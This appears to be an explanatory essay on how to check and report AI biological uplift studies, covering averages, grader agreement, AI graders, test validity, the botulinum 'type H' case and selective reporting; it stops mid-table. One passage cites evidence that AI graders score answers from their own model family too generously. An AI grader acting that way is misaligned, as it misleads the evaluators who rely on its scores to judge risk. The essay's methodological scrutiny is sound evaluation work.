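Averages over questions can mislead, just as averages over people can. The Planned Obsolescence post asks what it would mean if a model's 66% on a biology test came from scoring about 90% on one pathogen and 40% on another. The model might then give competent help with one dangerous project despite its middling overall score.

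### Checking whether an average is possible

Readers can sometimes find errors using only a published average and the group size, with a method called GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"). If 25 people each get a whole-number score, their total is a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04. An average of 5.48 is possible because 25 × 5.48 = 137, but 5.50 is impossible because it would need a total of 137.5.

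For groups of 25, three quarters of two-decimal averages of whole-number scores are impossible, so the check would catch about three in four random typing errors. It would work on one group's average for one of OpenAI's tasks, if the graders gave whole-number scores. It doesn't work on the headline gains of 0.88 and 0.25, which are differences between averages of 125 scores (25 people on five tasks). The possible values are only 0.008 apart, so every two-decimal number is possible. The check can't detect errors in any two-decimal average of 100 or more whole-number scores.

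Percentages are averages too, because each person counts as 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify what it told them. They had 57 participants, but no fraction of 57 or fewer people rounds to 83.1%. 64 out of 77 does, and all 22 percentages for the AI condition in their table of participants' behaviour fit a total of 77. The control percentages all fit a total of 68. The team may have counted people again for each set of tasks they worked on, which is the most likely explanation and a harmless one.

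The paper's abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This figure matches 69 out of 77, so it probably isn't a share of all participants. It also comes from an AI annotator that looked for complaints about safeguards in participants' written notes, and someone who didn't mention a problem may still have had one.

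The blog post on Planned Obsolescence gives a similar example. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 39.4% on a set of 41 biology questions, and four of the five results it reported were exactly 39.4%. No whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives that score, because 16 would be 39.0% and 17 would be 41.5%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used only some of the questions (13 out of 33, for example, is 39.4%).

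An average that looks impossible for the reported group size is a reason to ask the team about it, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Missing answers reduce the number of scores, and graders who split a disagreement may create half points. A team can prevent most false alarms by reporting the number of scores behind each average. If the team publishes participant-level scores, readers can calculate the averages themselves and don't need this check.

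### The risks of releasing scores

Scores can create an attention hazard if they reveal where AI helps most. OpenAI published charts of its results for each named stage. With GPT-4 the differences were small, but a similar chart for a much stronger model would be riskier. Replacing stage names with random letters, as suggested earlier, helps unless readers can match the letters to the stages. If they know that one stage is by far the hardest, they can identify its letter from the lowest scores. In that case the team should publish only total scores and give the task columns to trusted reviewers.

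A large overall effect is also an attention hazard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with little training could learn from their finding that AI can bring them up to expert level on some tests. They published it, without operational detail, because hiding it would leave policymakers and biosecurity specialists unaware of the change. This seems the right decision, since governments are unlikely to tighten safeguards against a danger they haven't heard of, and someone who wants to misuse a chatbot will probably try it anyway.

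The other main risk is to participants' privacy. Zhang and colleagues list the educational background of each of the ten people who answered the written questions, including one degree with an unusual specialism. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff who worked in person, so colleagues could probably recognise some of them. The list doesn't link anyone to a score, but the team would create that link if it released participant-level scores with the same descriptions.

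A leaked test score could do more harm in a biological uplift study than in most studies, where it would only be embarrassing. It might show that a particular person is good at planning biological attacks, which could damage their reputation or attract malicious interest. OpenAI's participants passed criminal background checks and signed confidentiality agreements, and the company limited how many people it recruited partly because each would learn something about biological threats.

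Removing names doesn't prevent identification. Suppose the invented team published each student's sex, one of four age bands and one of five courses. That makes 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 combinations for 100 students, an average of 2.5 students each, and some students would almost certainly be the only one in theirs. The team could merge categories until every combination included at least five people, or leave those columns out. Summary results can also expose people in small groups. If the team scored the coding task in the table above as pass or fail, the averages of 16.7% and 77.8% would fit one success among six people and seven among nine. Anyone who knew that a colleague was in the group of six could then make a good guess at that colleague's result.

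A reasonable division for most uplift studies would look like this:

| Column | Public file | File for trusted reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Random code | The same code |
| Group | AI or internet only | The same |
| Background | "Novice" or "expert" | Degrees, experience and earlier use of AI |
| Total score | Exact | Exact |
| Score on each task | Under random letters, or omitted if one task stands out | With task names |
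| Rule-breaking | Yes or no | What happened |
| Time taken | Rounded, or omitted | Exact |
| Written notes and searches | Omitted | Only if a reviewer needs them |

Readers could use the public file to recompute the main result, count the top scores, and check how excluding participants who broke the rules changes the results. The file wouldn't let them test whether experienced chatbot users gained more, so a reviewer would have to run that analysis and publish the answer.

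Some statisticians protect privacy by adding a small random error to each score. This is usually a bad choice for an uplift study, because readers could no longer reproduce the published averages exactly or tell a privacy adjustment from a mistake. Removing or merging the background columns protects participants and leaves the scores intact. Before people agree to take part, the team should also tell them which columns it plans to publish, because it can't recall the file once somebody has downloaded it.

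## Agreement between graders when the rubric is secret

A file of participants' scores lets outsiders repeat a team's calculations, but in a written study each score is an expert's judgement, based on a rubric that outsiders can't read. The team can still publish how closely its graders agreed, because it calculates agreement from the scores alone. If two biologists grade the same answers separately and give similar scores, the result doesn't depend much on which of them did the grading. (Active Site's laboratory trial largely avoided this problem by measuring samples with instruments.)

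### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It can be very misleading when most answers fail, as they often do when novices attempt hard tasks. Suppose the two biologists in the invented study separately mark 100 answers to one task as a pass or a fail:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 2 | 4 |
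| First grader fails | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100. But two graders who each passed six answers at random would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had passed half of the answers and they had disagreed on the same number, eight, kappa would be 0.84. In the table, the graders disagree on eight of the ten answers that at least one of them passed, and those answers matter most in a study of dangerous skills.

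Some researchers think kappa understates agreement when one outcome is rare. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, uses an alternative called Gwet's AC1 because very uneven labels can artificially lower other measures. For the table above, AC1 is 0.91. A team could describe the same grading as 92% agreement, an AC1 of 0.91 or a kappa of 0.29. It should publish the four counts, which contain no biology, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. It should also double-grade many answers, because even with 100 the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about −0.1 to 0.6.

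Plain kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 as just as bad a mismatch as scores of 1 and 10. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, usually by squaring them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the graders ÷ average squared gap that chance would produce)

Suppose one grader's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and the other grader always gives one point more. They never give the same score, so plain kappa is −0.11. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 14.3 = 0.93, because they rank the answers in the same order and their scores differ by only one point.

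The intraclass correlation (ICC), also called the reliability of the scores, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In the invented study, the standard deviation was 20 points, so the variance was 400. If 240 of that came from differences between the answers and 160 from inconsistent grading, the ICC would be 240 ÷ 400 = 0.6.

A team that reports an ICC has to say which version it used. Averaging two graders halves the grading variance, which raises the ICC in this example to 240 ÷ 320 = 0.75. Some versions also leave out consistent differences in harshness between graders. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Human raters scored one criterion from 0 to 4 and agreed unanimously on only 17% of students' answers. An ICC that averages over the raters and leaves out consistent harshness was 0.86.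 Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two graders, was 0.31.

### How unreliable grading hides uplift

Random grading errors don't change the expected gap between two groups, but they spread out the scores within each group. Since a standardised effect is the gap divided by this spread, it shrinks:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability = 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39

A study needs about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.5, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the scores have a reliability of 0.6, the observed effect shrinks to 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises to 64 ÷ 0.6, or about 107 per group. A team that recruits only 64 per group has about a 59% chance of detecting the effect.

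Careless grading makes a finding of "no significant uplift" more likely, which favors a developer that wants to release its model. Noisy grading is not a good reason to dismiss a finding of uplift. But if a study finds no uplift and doesn't report how well its graders agreed, readers can't tell whether the AI failed to help or the grading was too inconsistent to show it.

Readers who know the reliability can estimate how large the effect would have been without the noise. In the invented study, the top of the interval was 14 points, or 0.7 standard deviations. Dividing by √0.6 raises this to 0.9. The correction makes the result less reassuring, but the result still isn't evidence of uplift, because the bottom of the interval remains below zero.

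Biased grading is a separate problem because it can create the appearance of uplift as well as hide real uplift. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and suggested that this might partly explain their higher completeness scores. If two graders both reward length, their scores will be wrong even though they agree closely.

### OpenAI's three checks

OpenAI's 2024 study reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a detailed rubric for each task. One of Gryphon's experts, who had a PhD in virology and more than ten years' experience, scored the answers. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an AI model then checked them. Both experts were blinded.

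This procedure can catch obvious mistakes, but it isn't independent double grading. A person asked to confirm a score of 6 will probably accept it unless it looks clearly wrong, even if they would have given a 4 themselves. OpenAI doesn't report how closely the graders agreed, or how often the second expert or the AI model changed a score.

If the second expert had graded a random 100 of the study's 500 answers from scratch, OpenAI could have published a reliability figure for each of its three expert-scored scales without revealing anything about the tasks. These figures would have been especially useful because missing an early step cancelled the points for later ones, so two experts who disagreed about that step could have given scores many points apart.

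### RAND's red-team study

For the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used eight expert graders. Teams of three people played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack over seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. The 12 main teams covered four scenarios. In each scenario, one team used only the internet, while two others also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. The researchers added three more teams, all with chatbots, to test whether people's backgrounds made a difference.

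Four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main outcome, called viability, was the square root of the biology rating times the security rating, so a plan that was weak in either area scored low. The experts used the Delphi method, a structured way of combining opinions. They first rated the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest rating explained that rating first, followed by the expert who gave the highest and then the others. Everyone then submitted a final rating.

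The main teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those using the internet without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (P = 0.64). The graders rated none of the plans satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues published the viability score of every team, which lets readers recompute the result. A t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads gives the same P value of 0.64, and a 95% interval from about 1.2 points lower with a chatbot to 0.8 points higher. The upper end would be a 23% improvement on the internet teams' average, so the study doesn't rule out moderate uplift. Mouton and colleagues say detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Their t-value of 0.49 suggests about 16 times, because the t-value grows with the square root of the sample size and would have to quadruple to reach significance.

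The report gives much less information on agreement. It includes no agreement statistic, but says the experts were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases" and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. Elsewhere it says that the formal process lowered scores by more than 0.50 on average, which is more than twice the difference between the groups. Both statements could be true if the experts agreed at first and then all became slightly more pessimistic. If scores fell more for some teams than for others, the process could have created or hidden a difference between the groups. The report doesn't include the initial ratings, which would show whether the drop was uneven and contain no biology.

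One of the extra teams, whose members were very experienced with chatbots, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Walsh notes that this was almost double the score of the corresponding main teams. But the team finished late, so only four experts rated its plan, and they didn't hold the formal discussion. If its score had fallen by 0.50 like the others, it would have been about 4.7, below the best main team's 5.11. Mouton and colleagues disclose the different treatment, but the ranking alone doesn't show it.

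The report also doesn't say whether the experts knew which teams had a chatbot. Two of the eight experts worked at RAND and two at Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that supplied all 45 participants. Some may therefore have graded colleagues, which makes blinding more important.

RAND withheld the attack plans, the individual experts' ratings and the names of the chatbots, which appear only as "LLM A" and "LLM B". Mouton and colleagues say they left out the names so that individual examples wouldn't mislead readers about the risk of a particular model. But they printed excerpts from four conversations on hazardous subjects, after editing the users' prompts, and argued that similar information was already public.

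These choices seem backwards. Naming a chatbot is usually much less hazardous than quoting its advice, and Walsh argues that future evaluators should state clearly which models they use. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users' results may reflect its safeguards more than its knowledge. Without its name, readers can't compare it with a model that refuses less.

The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers benchmarks and came out after both studies, but its advice on grading would suit the studies well. Under the standard, evaluators report how many people graded each answer, whether the graders were blinded, how they settled disagreements and how closely they agreed. A general statement that agreement was high earns half credit, and full credit requires a suitable statistic. If no statistic is suitable, perhaps because there are too few answers, evaluators can explain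 why and describe the disagreements in words.

### Automated graders

Experts are expensive, so many evaluators now use an AI model to grade answers. They can check the model's grades by having experts grade a sample of the same answers and publishing the level of agreement. Recent results from other fields suggest that this agreement depends heavily on the kind of answer being graded.

Short factual answers are easy to grade consistently. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 such answers. Kappa was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between each of them and the AI grader.

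Graders find it harder to agree on longer and more subjective work. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. They went through several rounds of training to align their scores, but kappa between them was still only 0.45 to 0.64. The AI grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, which the paper presents as support for automated grading. That is a reasonable case for using an AI grader to cut costs, but it doesn't show that the AI grader's scores are more reliable than the experts'.

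Agreement also depends on the scoring scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compares AI and human grading of long research reports using macro F1, which averages how well the AI identifies each possible grade. Macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 when graders marked each rubric item as met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. A team that wants consistent scores for a hazardous task should therefore probably use many yes-or-no items instead of one overall mark out of ten.

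Graders can also agree on total scores while disagreeing on the parts. *iRULER* (2026), a study of essay feedback, reports a weighted kappa of 0.88 between experts and an AI grader for total scores, but agreement of only 0.53 to 0.73 for individual criteria. A biology team that wants to draw conclusions about a single stage of work needs to publish the agreement for that stage, with a random letter in place of the stage's name.

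An AI grader that agrees with human graders on one test may not agree with them on another. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that the strongest commercial models differed from human graders on two computer-science exams no more than the humans differed from each other. It still advises checking an AI grader on the exam it will grade. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) found that consumer chatbots differed significantly from human graders on postgraduate medical answers. Those chatbots are now out of date, but a hazardous biology task is probably closer to specialist medicine than to a computer-science exam.

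In an uplift study, one group's answers may contain text that a chatbot wrote. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them too generously, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The study of short answers found no such bias when a Gemini model graded answers from Gemini and GPT-4o, but long plans contain much more text whose style a grader could recognise. Teams should report agreement between the AI grader and the experts separately for each group, because an overall figure could easily hide that the AI grader is more generous than the experts only when participants had a chatbot.

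### Agreeing on a bad rubric

Graders' scores can agree perfectly even when the rubric scores the wrong things. If the rubric leaves out the step where novices usually fail, two careful biologists will both leave it out of their scores, and their kappa could still be 1.

Clarifying a rubric can make AI graders agree more with each other without making them agree more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI models from three companies grade texts that already had human ratings. They found the parts of each rubric on which the models disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha between the models by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. The models' agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. Rewriting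 other parts of the rubric instead produced little of the gain in alpha, so the gain came mostly from choosing the disputed parts.

Han and Kim found no clear improvement of either kind on medical conversations or general dialogue. Human graders might also respond differently to clearer rubrics. But the result is a good reason not to treat high agreement as proof of a good rubric, especially if the team revised the rubric until its graders agreed.

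Adding more AI graders may not help much, because they can share the same blind spots. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that AI models agreed with one another more than experts did on long answers to questions about research on microbes and cancer. Similar training data may partly explain this, though the models also wrote more than the experts, which gave their answers more chances to overlap. The study did not test the models as graders, but a panel of similar AI graders could have the same problem.

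A second rubric can test whether the results depend on how the first was written, which a second grader using the first rubric can't. The team gives the tasks to another group of experts, who write their own rubric without seeing the first. New graders then use it to score the same answers. The team can keep both rubrics secret and publish the uplift under each, along with the correlation between the two sets of scores.

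To interpret the correlation, readers also need the reliability of each set of scores. Two rubrics that measure exactly the same skill can't be expected to correlate more strongly than:

√(reliability of first × reliability of second)

The reliability of two rubrics' scores limits how strongly those scores can correlate. If both reliabilities are 0.6, the limit is 0.6, so a correlation of 0.5 means that the rubrics mostly reward the same things. If both are 0.9, the limit is 0.9, and the same correlation means they reward quite different things.

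Suppose the invented study finds an uplift of 6 points with the first rubric and 12 with the second. The team should ask a trusted reviewer to compare the two rubrics and publish a sentence on why they differ. It shouldn't simply average the two results, because the second rubric may include a skill that the first one missed. The team also needs to name one rubric in advance as the basis for its primary outcome, or it could pick the more convenient result afterwards.

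Writing a second rubric takes scarce expert time and creates another hazardous document to protect. The second rubric is also of limited use if its writers trained in the same laboratory as the first group and share their assumptions about what novices find hard. The extra work and risk seem worthwhile for a study whose result could justify releasing a model, and at least one of the new writers should have recent experience teaching beginners in a laboratory.

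## What published numbers cannot show about unpublished tasks

Even a second rubric only scores answers to the same tasks. If outsiders can't read those tasks, a team might argue that they don't need to:

1. The team fixed its plan before it saw any results.
2. The published numbers follow from the participants' scores.
3. The graders scored the answers reliably.
4. Therefore the study supports the team's claim about danger, for example that a chatbot doesn't help novices towards a biological weapon.

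Outsiders can check the first three statements without reading the tasks. But those statements support only the conclusion that the chatbot didn't clearly raise scores on ten particular tasks. To support a claim about weapons, the team also has to show that its tasks have construct validity, meaning that people who score higher on them are better at the dangerous work.

Suppose two teams run the invented study. One asks students to summarise published papers, and the other asks them to work out why an experiment failed. In both studies the chatbot group averages 46 and the internet group 40, with the same spread of scores and the same agreement between graders. The numbers in the two teams' public files could be identical, so a reader could not calculate from them which team measured something that matters in a laboratory.

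### The botulinum "type H" case

Microbiologists faced a similar problem in 2013, when an alarming finding was published without the evidence others needed to check it. On 7 October, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers by a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health. The team reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, "type H", and said that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. At Arnon's request, the journal waived its usual rule and let the team withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, in case somebody used it to make a weapon.

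In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision as responsible and said they knew of no earlier life-science paper redacted for security reasons. But they asked how other scientists would get the data to confirm the work.

For a while, other scientists couldn't check the claim. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that Arnon turned down requests from botulism researchers for the bacterial strain or its sequence. One of them, Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could critically evaluate the claim without access to the materials. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. The journal's editors said they had expected the team to share the strain with reputable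 scientists.

The stated reason for the secrecy was also partly wrong. The California department told the media that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted that the agencies hadn't asked for this.

Within a year of getting the strain, other laboratories found that the main safety claim was mistaken. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported in December that the antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile worked. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence the same month. The full study by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin appeared on 10 June 2015, 20 months after the original papers, and concluded that the toxin was a variant of a known type.

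Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, told the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre, her guess about the discrepancy. The California team had used an older antitoxin developed for the US military, which may have been weaker than the current one. If she is right, the original experiments may have been sound. The mistake was to conclude that no antitoxin works because this one failed. An uplift study can make the same mistake if it concludes that a chatbot doesn't help because it didn't help with the tasks tested.

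Paul Keim, who co-wrote the 2013 editorial, thought that sharing the strain with vetted laboratories had worked but should have started sooner. He also argued that the team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements, perhaps through a neutral third party or with a set release date. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) use the case in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* as an example of how too much caution can complicate risk assessment. They judge that the worst plausible misuse of this toxin was a terror weapon, not a global catastrophe, which favours at least limited disclosure. Releasing tasks about pandemic viruses would need a much stronger reason.

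This is only one case, and people remember it because the secrecy went badly. It may even be too encouraging a guide to uplift studies. Federal officials pressed for the strain for about two years because the claim was frightening, and they would have much less reason to press if a study mistakenly claimed that a chatbot was harmless.

### Righetti's critique of the o1-preview tests

Outsiders can sometimes find problems with a test's validity without seeing its questions. Luca Righetti, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, did this in autumn 2024 in the Planned Obsolescence post mentioned earlier.

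OpenAI had just released o1-preview, which it rated a "medium" risk because the model helped experts plan attacks. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could meaningfully help novices, and OpenAI had committed not to release such a model without extra safeguards. It said that o1-preview fell short of "high" because making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. OpenAI was developing a real laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but it released the model before finishing that work, so its evidence came from three multiple-choice tests.

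Righetti reasoned that a test can rule out dangerous help only if it is clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly fails it.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | Plausibly |
| Gryphon's test of practical know-how (unpublished) | 69.1% | Not reported | Hard to say without sample questions |
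| Cloning Scenarios (planning multi-step DNA work) | 39.4% | 60% | Probably not |

None of the three tests met both conditions. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as the experts, but OpenAI left out the human score, so readers could learn this only from the people who had created the test. Mistakes in Gryphon's test could explain why the model scored only 69% on it. In one well-known set of difficult science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's test had a similar problem, the model might already have matched the experts.

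The model did trail the experts on Cloning Scenarios, scoring roughly halfway between them and guessing, which gives about 20%. But the test is meant to measure help with professional research, and a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he wasn't sure OpenAI could either.

This is a strong critique, and Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make it possible. (He disclosed that his employer had funded two of the three tests.) He still needed more than scores and baselines to judge how hard the tests were. He relied on public descriptions of the questions in ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, but for the unpublished test he could say only what seemed plausible.

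The replies to the post show another way to use published scores. If two tests measure the same skill, a model that does better on one should usually do better on the other. BioLP-bench's creator, whose test also covers troubleshooting laboratory instructions, pointed out that GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench, while an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7%. GPT-4o was only slightly ahead on ProtocolQA but scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench.

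Another reader replied that BioLP-bench might just be harder, since o1-preview and human experts both scored about half as high on it as on ProtocolQA. That explains the lower scores, but not why the gap between the two models changed so much. The human comparison is also unreliable, because the experts on BioLP-bench were graduate students and those on ProtocolQA were more senior. So the scores are a good reason to suspect that the tests measure different things, but somebody has to read the questions to find out which is closer to laboratory work.

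### Epoch AI's assessment of company tests

In June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of the biological tests of eight AI companies. Ho and Berg found that models had reached the top of most of the publicly described question sets. They thought a low score on such a test was reassuring, but a high score was much harder to interpret.

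By reading the questions in two tests, Ho and Berg came to criticisms that readers could not have made from average scores. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions. Those errors may not resemble the ones that people make in practice, and a real attacker could just look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought that the other test, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often felt like a science quiz.

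They could say much less about unpublished tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. It set the level for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who used only the internet, which was 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't give the range. It also used a "raw uplift" figure of 0.8 without explaining how this related to the fivefold threshold. Ho and Berg suggested that Anthropic had divided the gain by the AI group's score, which would make the two figures agree:

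(5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8

Security can't explain these omissions, though Ho and Berg accept that it might explain the missing rubric.

They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely right to add safeguards because the tests couldn't rule it out.

Testing had already improved in some ways since o1-preview. OpenAI had made its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and Anthropic's reporting had grown from a few paragraphs on two or three tests for Claude 3 to more than ten pages on ten tests for Claude Opus 4. But OpenAI's section on biological risk was much shorter for o3 than for o1, and Ho and Berg found no published biological results from four of the eight companies.

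The more important change came later, when researchers published trials in real laboratories. Active Site's trial, which had Righetti as a senior author, tested the hands-on skills that multiple-choice tests had left out. The team chose AI models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and a virology test, yet access to those models didn't significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core sequence. High scores on written tests were a poor guide to what beginners could do with a model's help.

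### What the partial remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the categories of the tasks. If the invented team says that four tasks cover planning, three cover acquiring materials and three cover troubleshooting, readers can see that none involves hands-on work. This takes almost no effort and reveals little hazardous information if the categories are broad. But broad categories can also hide much about what the tasks measure. OpenAI's test of "tacit knowledge" was multiple choice, and Ho and Berg note that such tests generally don't measure the physical skill that people learn by doing.

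Redacted examples show readers what a category means in practice, as long as the team doesn't choose the most impressive ones. Suppose five of the ten tasks test practical judgement and five test only recall. One randomly chosen example has a 50% chance of being practical, which would give readers too good an impression of the test. Three examples would all be practical only 8% of the time:

(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 8%

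A team that published redacted versions of three of its ten tasks would reveal something about those tasks. It may also have to write replacements, since later models could train on the published ones. Heavy redaction can remove the detail that readers need to judge whether a task is realistic.

Expert baselines are safer to publish. If working biologists average 75 on the invented study's tasks and students with only the internet average 40, the tasks measure something that biologists have and students lack. If the biologists average 42, the tasks probably don't measure biological skill. Collecting a baseline mainly takes specialists' time, and the result can still mislead, because biologists would also outscore students on a biology vocabulary quiz.

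Very low expert scores are hard to interpret too. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model in mid-2025 scored 43.8%. Ho and Berg could read how the test's writers had reviewed the questions, and they thought the test unusually informative. If a company reported the same scores for a secret test, readers couldn't tell whether experts did badly because the questions were very difficult or because the answer key was wrong.

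### Harmless tasks that a team can describe in full

A surrogate task is a harmless task that a team chooses because it needs the same skills as a hazardous one. It lets the team publish nearly everything about the test.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person could attempt the three-day procedure twice.

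The team published one row per participant, so readers can check its count of successes. The team reported that four people with ChatGPT and three without it completed the task. But it defined success as detecting the protein, and the table shows that one of the people counted in each group had no detectable protein at the end. By that definition, three people with ChatGPT and two without it succeeded. With either count, if ChatGPT made no difference, its group would still come out ahead half the time by chance.

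The team itself calls the study too small for statistical conclusions. It also found that the task didn't separate the groups well, partly because staff helped anyone who got stuck. It recommends that future tasks should be, in order of importance:

- safe, even when a beginner makes a mistake;
- resolving, meaning that few people can complete them without AI;
- representative of what an attacker would do;
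- segmented, so that someone who fails one stage can still try the next;
- objective, with measurements in place of an observer's opinion.

A team that puts safety before representativeness will give up realism whenever the two conflict. The Los Alamos team thinks that finding a task that is both resolving and representative would take immense trial and error. It suggests making ordinary tasks harder instead, for example by limiting time or mislabelling samples. This would spread out the scores, but someone would still have to show that the added difficulties resemble those an attacker would face.

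Active Site could also publish its objectives, materials and pass marks, because novices worked with harmless stand-ins. Even so, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing and authorise publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had one representative each on the board. This review is a reasonable safeguard against releasing something dangerous, but a board without funders would be more convincing to readers who worry about selective disclosure.

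### From the surrogate to the threat

When a study uses a surrogate task, readers can see everything about the test, but they have to accept that it stands in for a task they can't see. The Los Alamos team calls its task a "reasonable proxy" for procedures that could be useful to a malicious actor. That claim is probably fair, since the basic techniques are common in biology, but the pilot didn't test it.

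Hong and colleagues gave participants in Active Site's trial a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a lab. Participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project, and the researchers simplified some tasks, especially molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

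A part that the trial left out could reverse its conclusion. Suppose 6% of novices can do the laboratory work, with or without AI. Suppose also that 10% could obtain what they need without AI and 30% with it, and that the two abilities are independent. Then:

- without AI, 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6% succeed at both;
- with AI, 0.06 × 0.30 = 1.8% succeed at both.

AI could triple the overall chance of success by helping with steps outside the laboratory, and a perfectly run laboratory trial would still show no uplift. If nobody could obtain the materials with or without AI, even a large uplift in the laboratory would not change the danger.

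AI may also help more or less with a dangerous task than with its harmless stand-in. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Good videos probably exist for common laboratory techniques but not for the most hazardous work, so a control group attempting the dangerous task might struggle more, and AI might help more. But a chatbot may know less about procedures that few people have published, or refuse to discuss them. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, so the trial's results don't show how much ordinary safeguards would reduce the help AI gives.

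Ho and Berg expect laboratory trials to produce errors in both directions. A trial may exaggerate the danger if its task is too simple or it supplies equipment that an attacker would lack. It may understate the danger if it is too short, or if its participants are less determined than someone planning an attack.

A team can make this inference easier to judge by publishing a list, in broad categories, of the skills its surrogate task shares with the threat and the stages the surrogate leaves out. But a vetted specialist who knows the hazardous work still has to check the list for missing stages.

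## Selective reporting of outcomes and whole studies

All the checks described so far apply to results that a team chose to publish. Even if the team used realistic tasks, graded carefully and calculated those results correctly, it can still mislead readers by leaving out other results because of what they showed.

### Five ways to be selective

Suppose the team in the invented study also recorded how long each student took, how many tasks they finished and how many serious errors they made. It could then select what readers see in at least five ways:

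- **Dropping an outcome.** The chatbot group makes far fewer serious errors, and the paper never mentions errors.
- **Switching outcomes.** The team planned to treat total score as the main result, but the paper gives that place to time taken, which came out more conveniently.
- **Choosing an analysis.** The team compares the groups with and without the five rule-breakers and reports the version it prefers.
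- **Choosing the timing.** The team looks at the scores of the first 50 students and stops there if it likes them.
- **Leaving the study unpublished.** The team dislikes the result and says nothing.

| What the team does | Does a public preregistration expose it? | Do released scores? | Does a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
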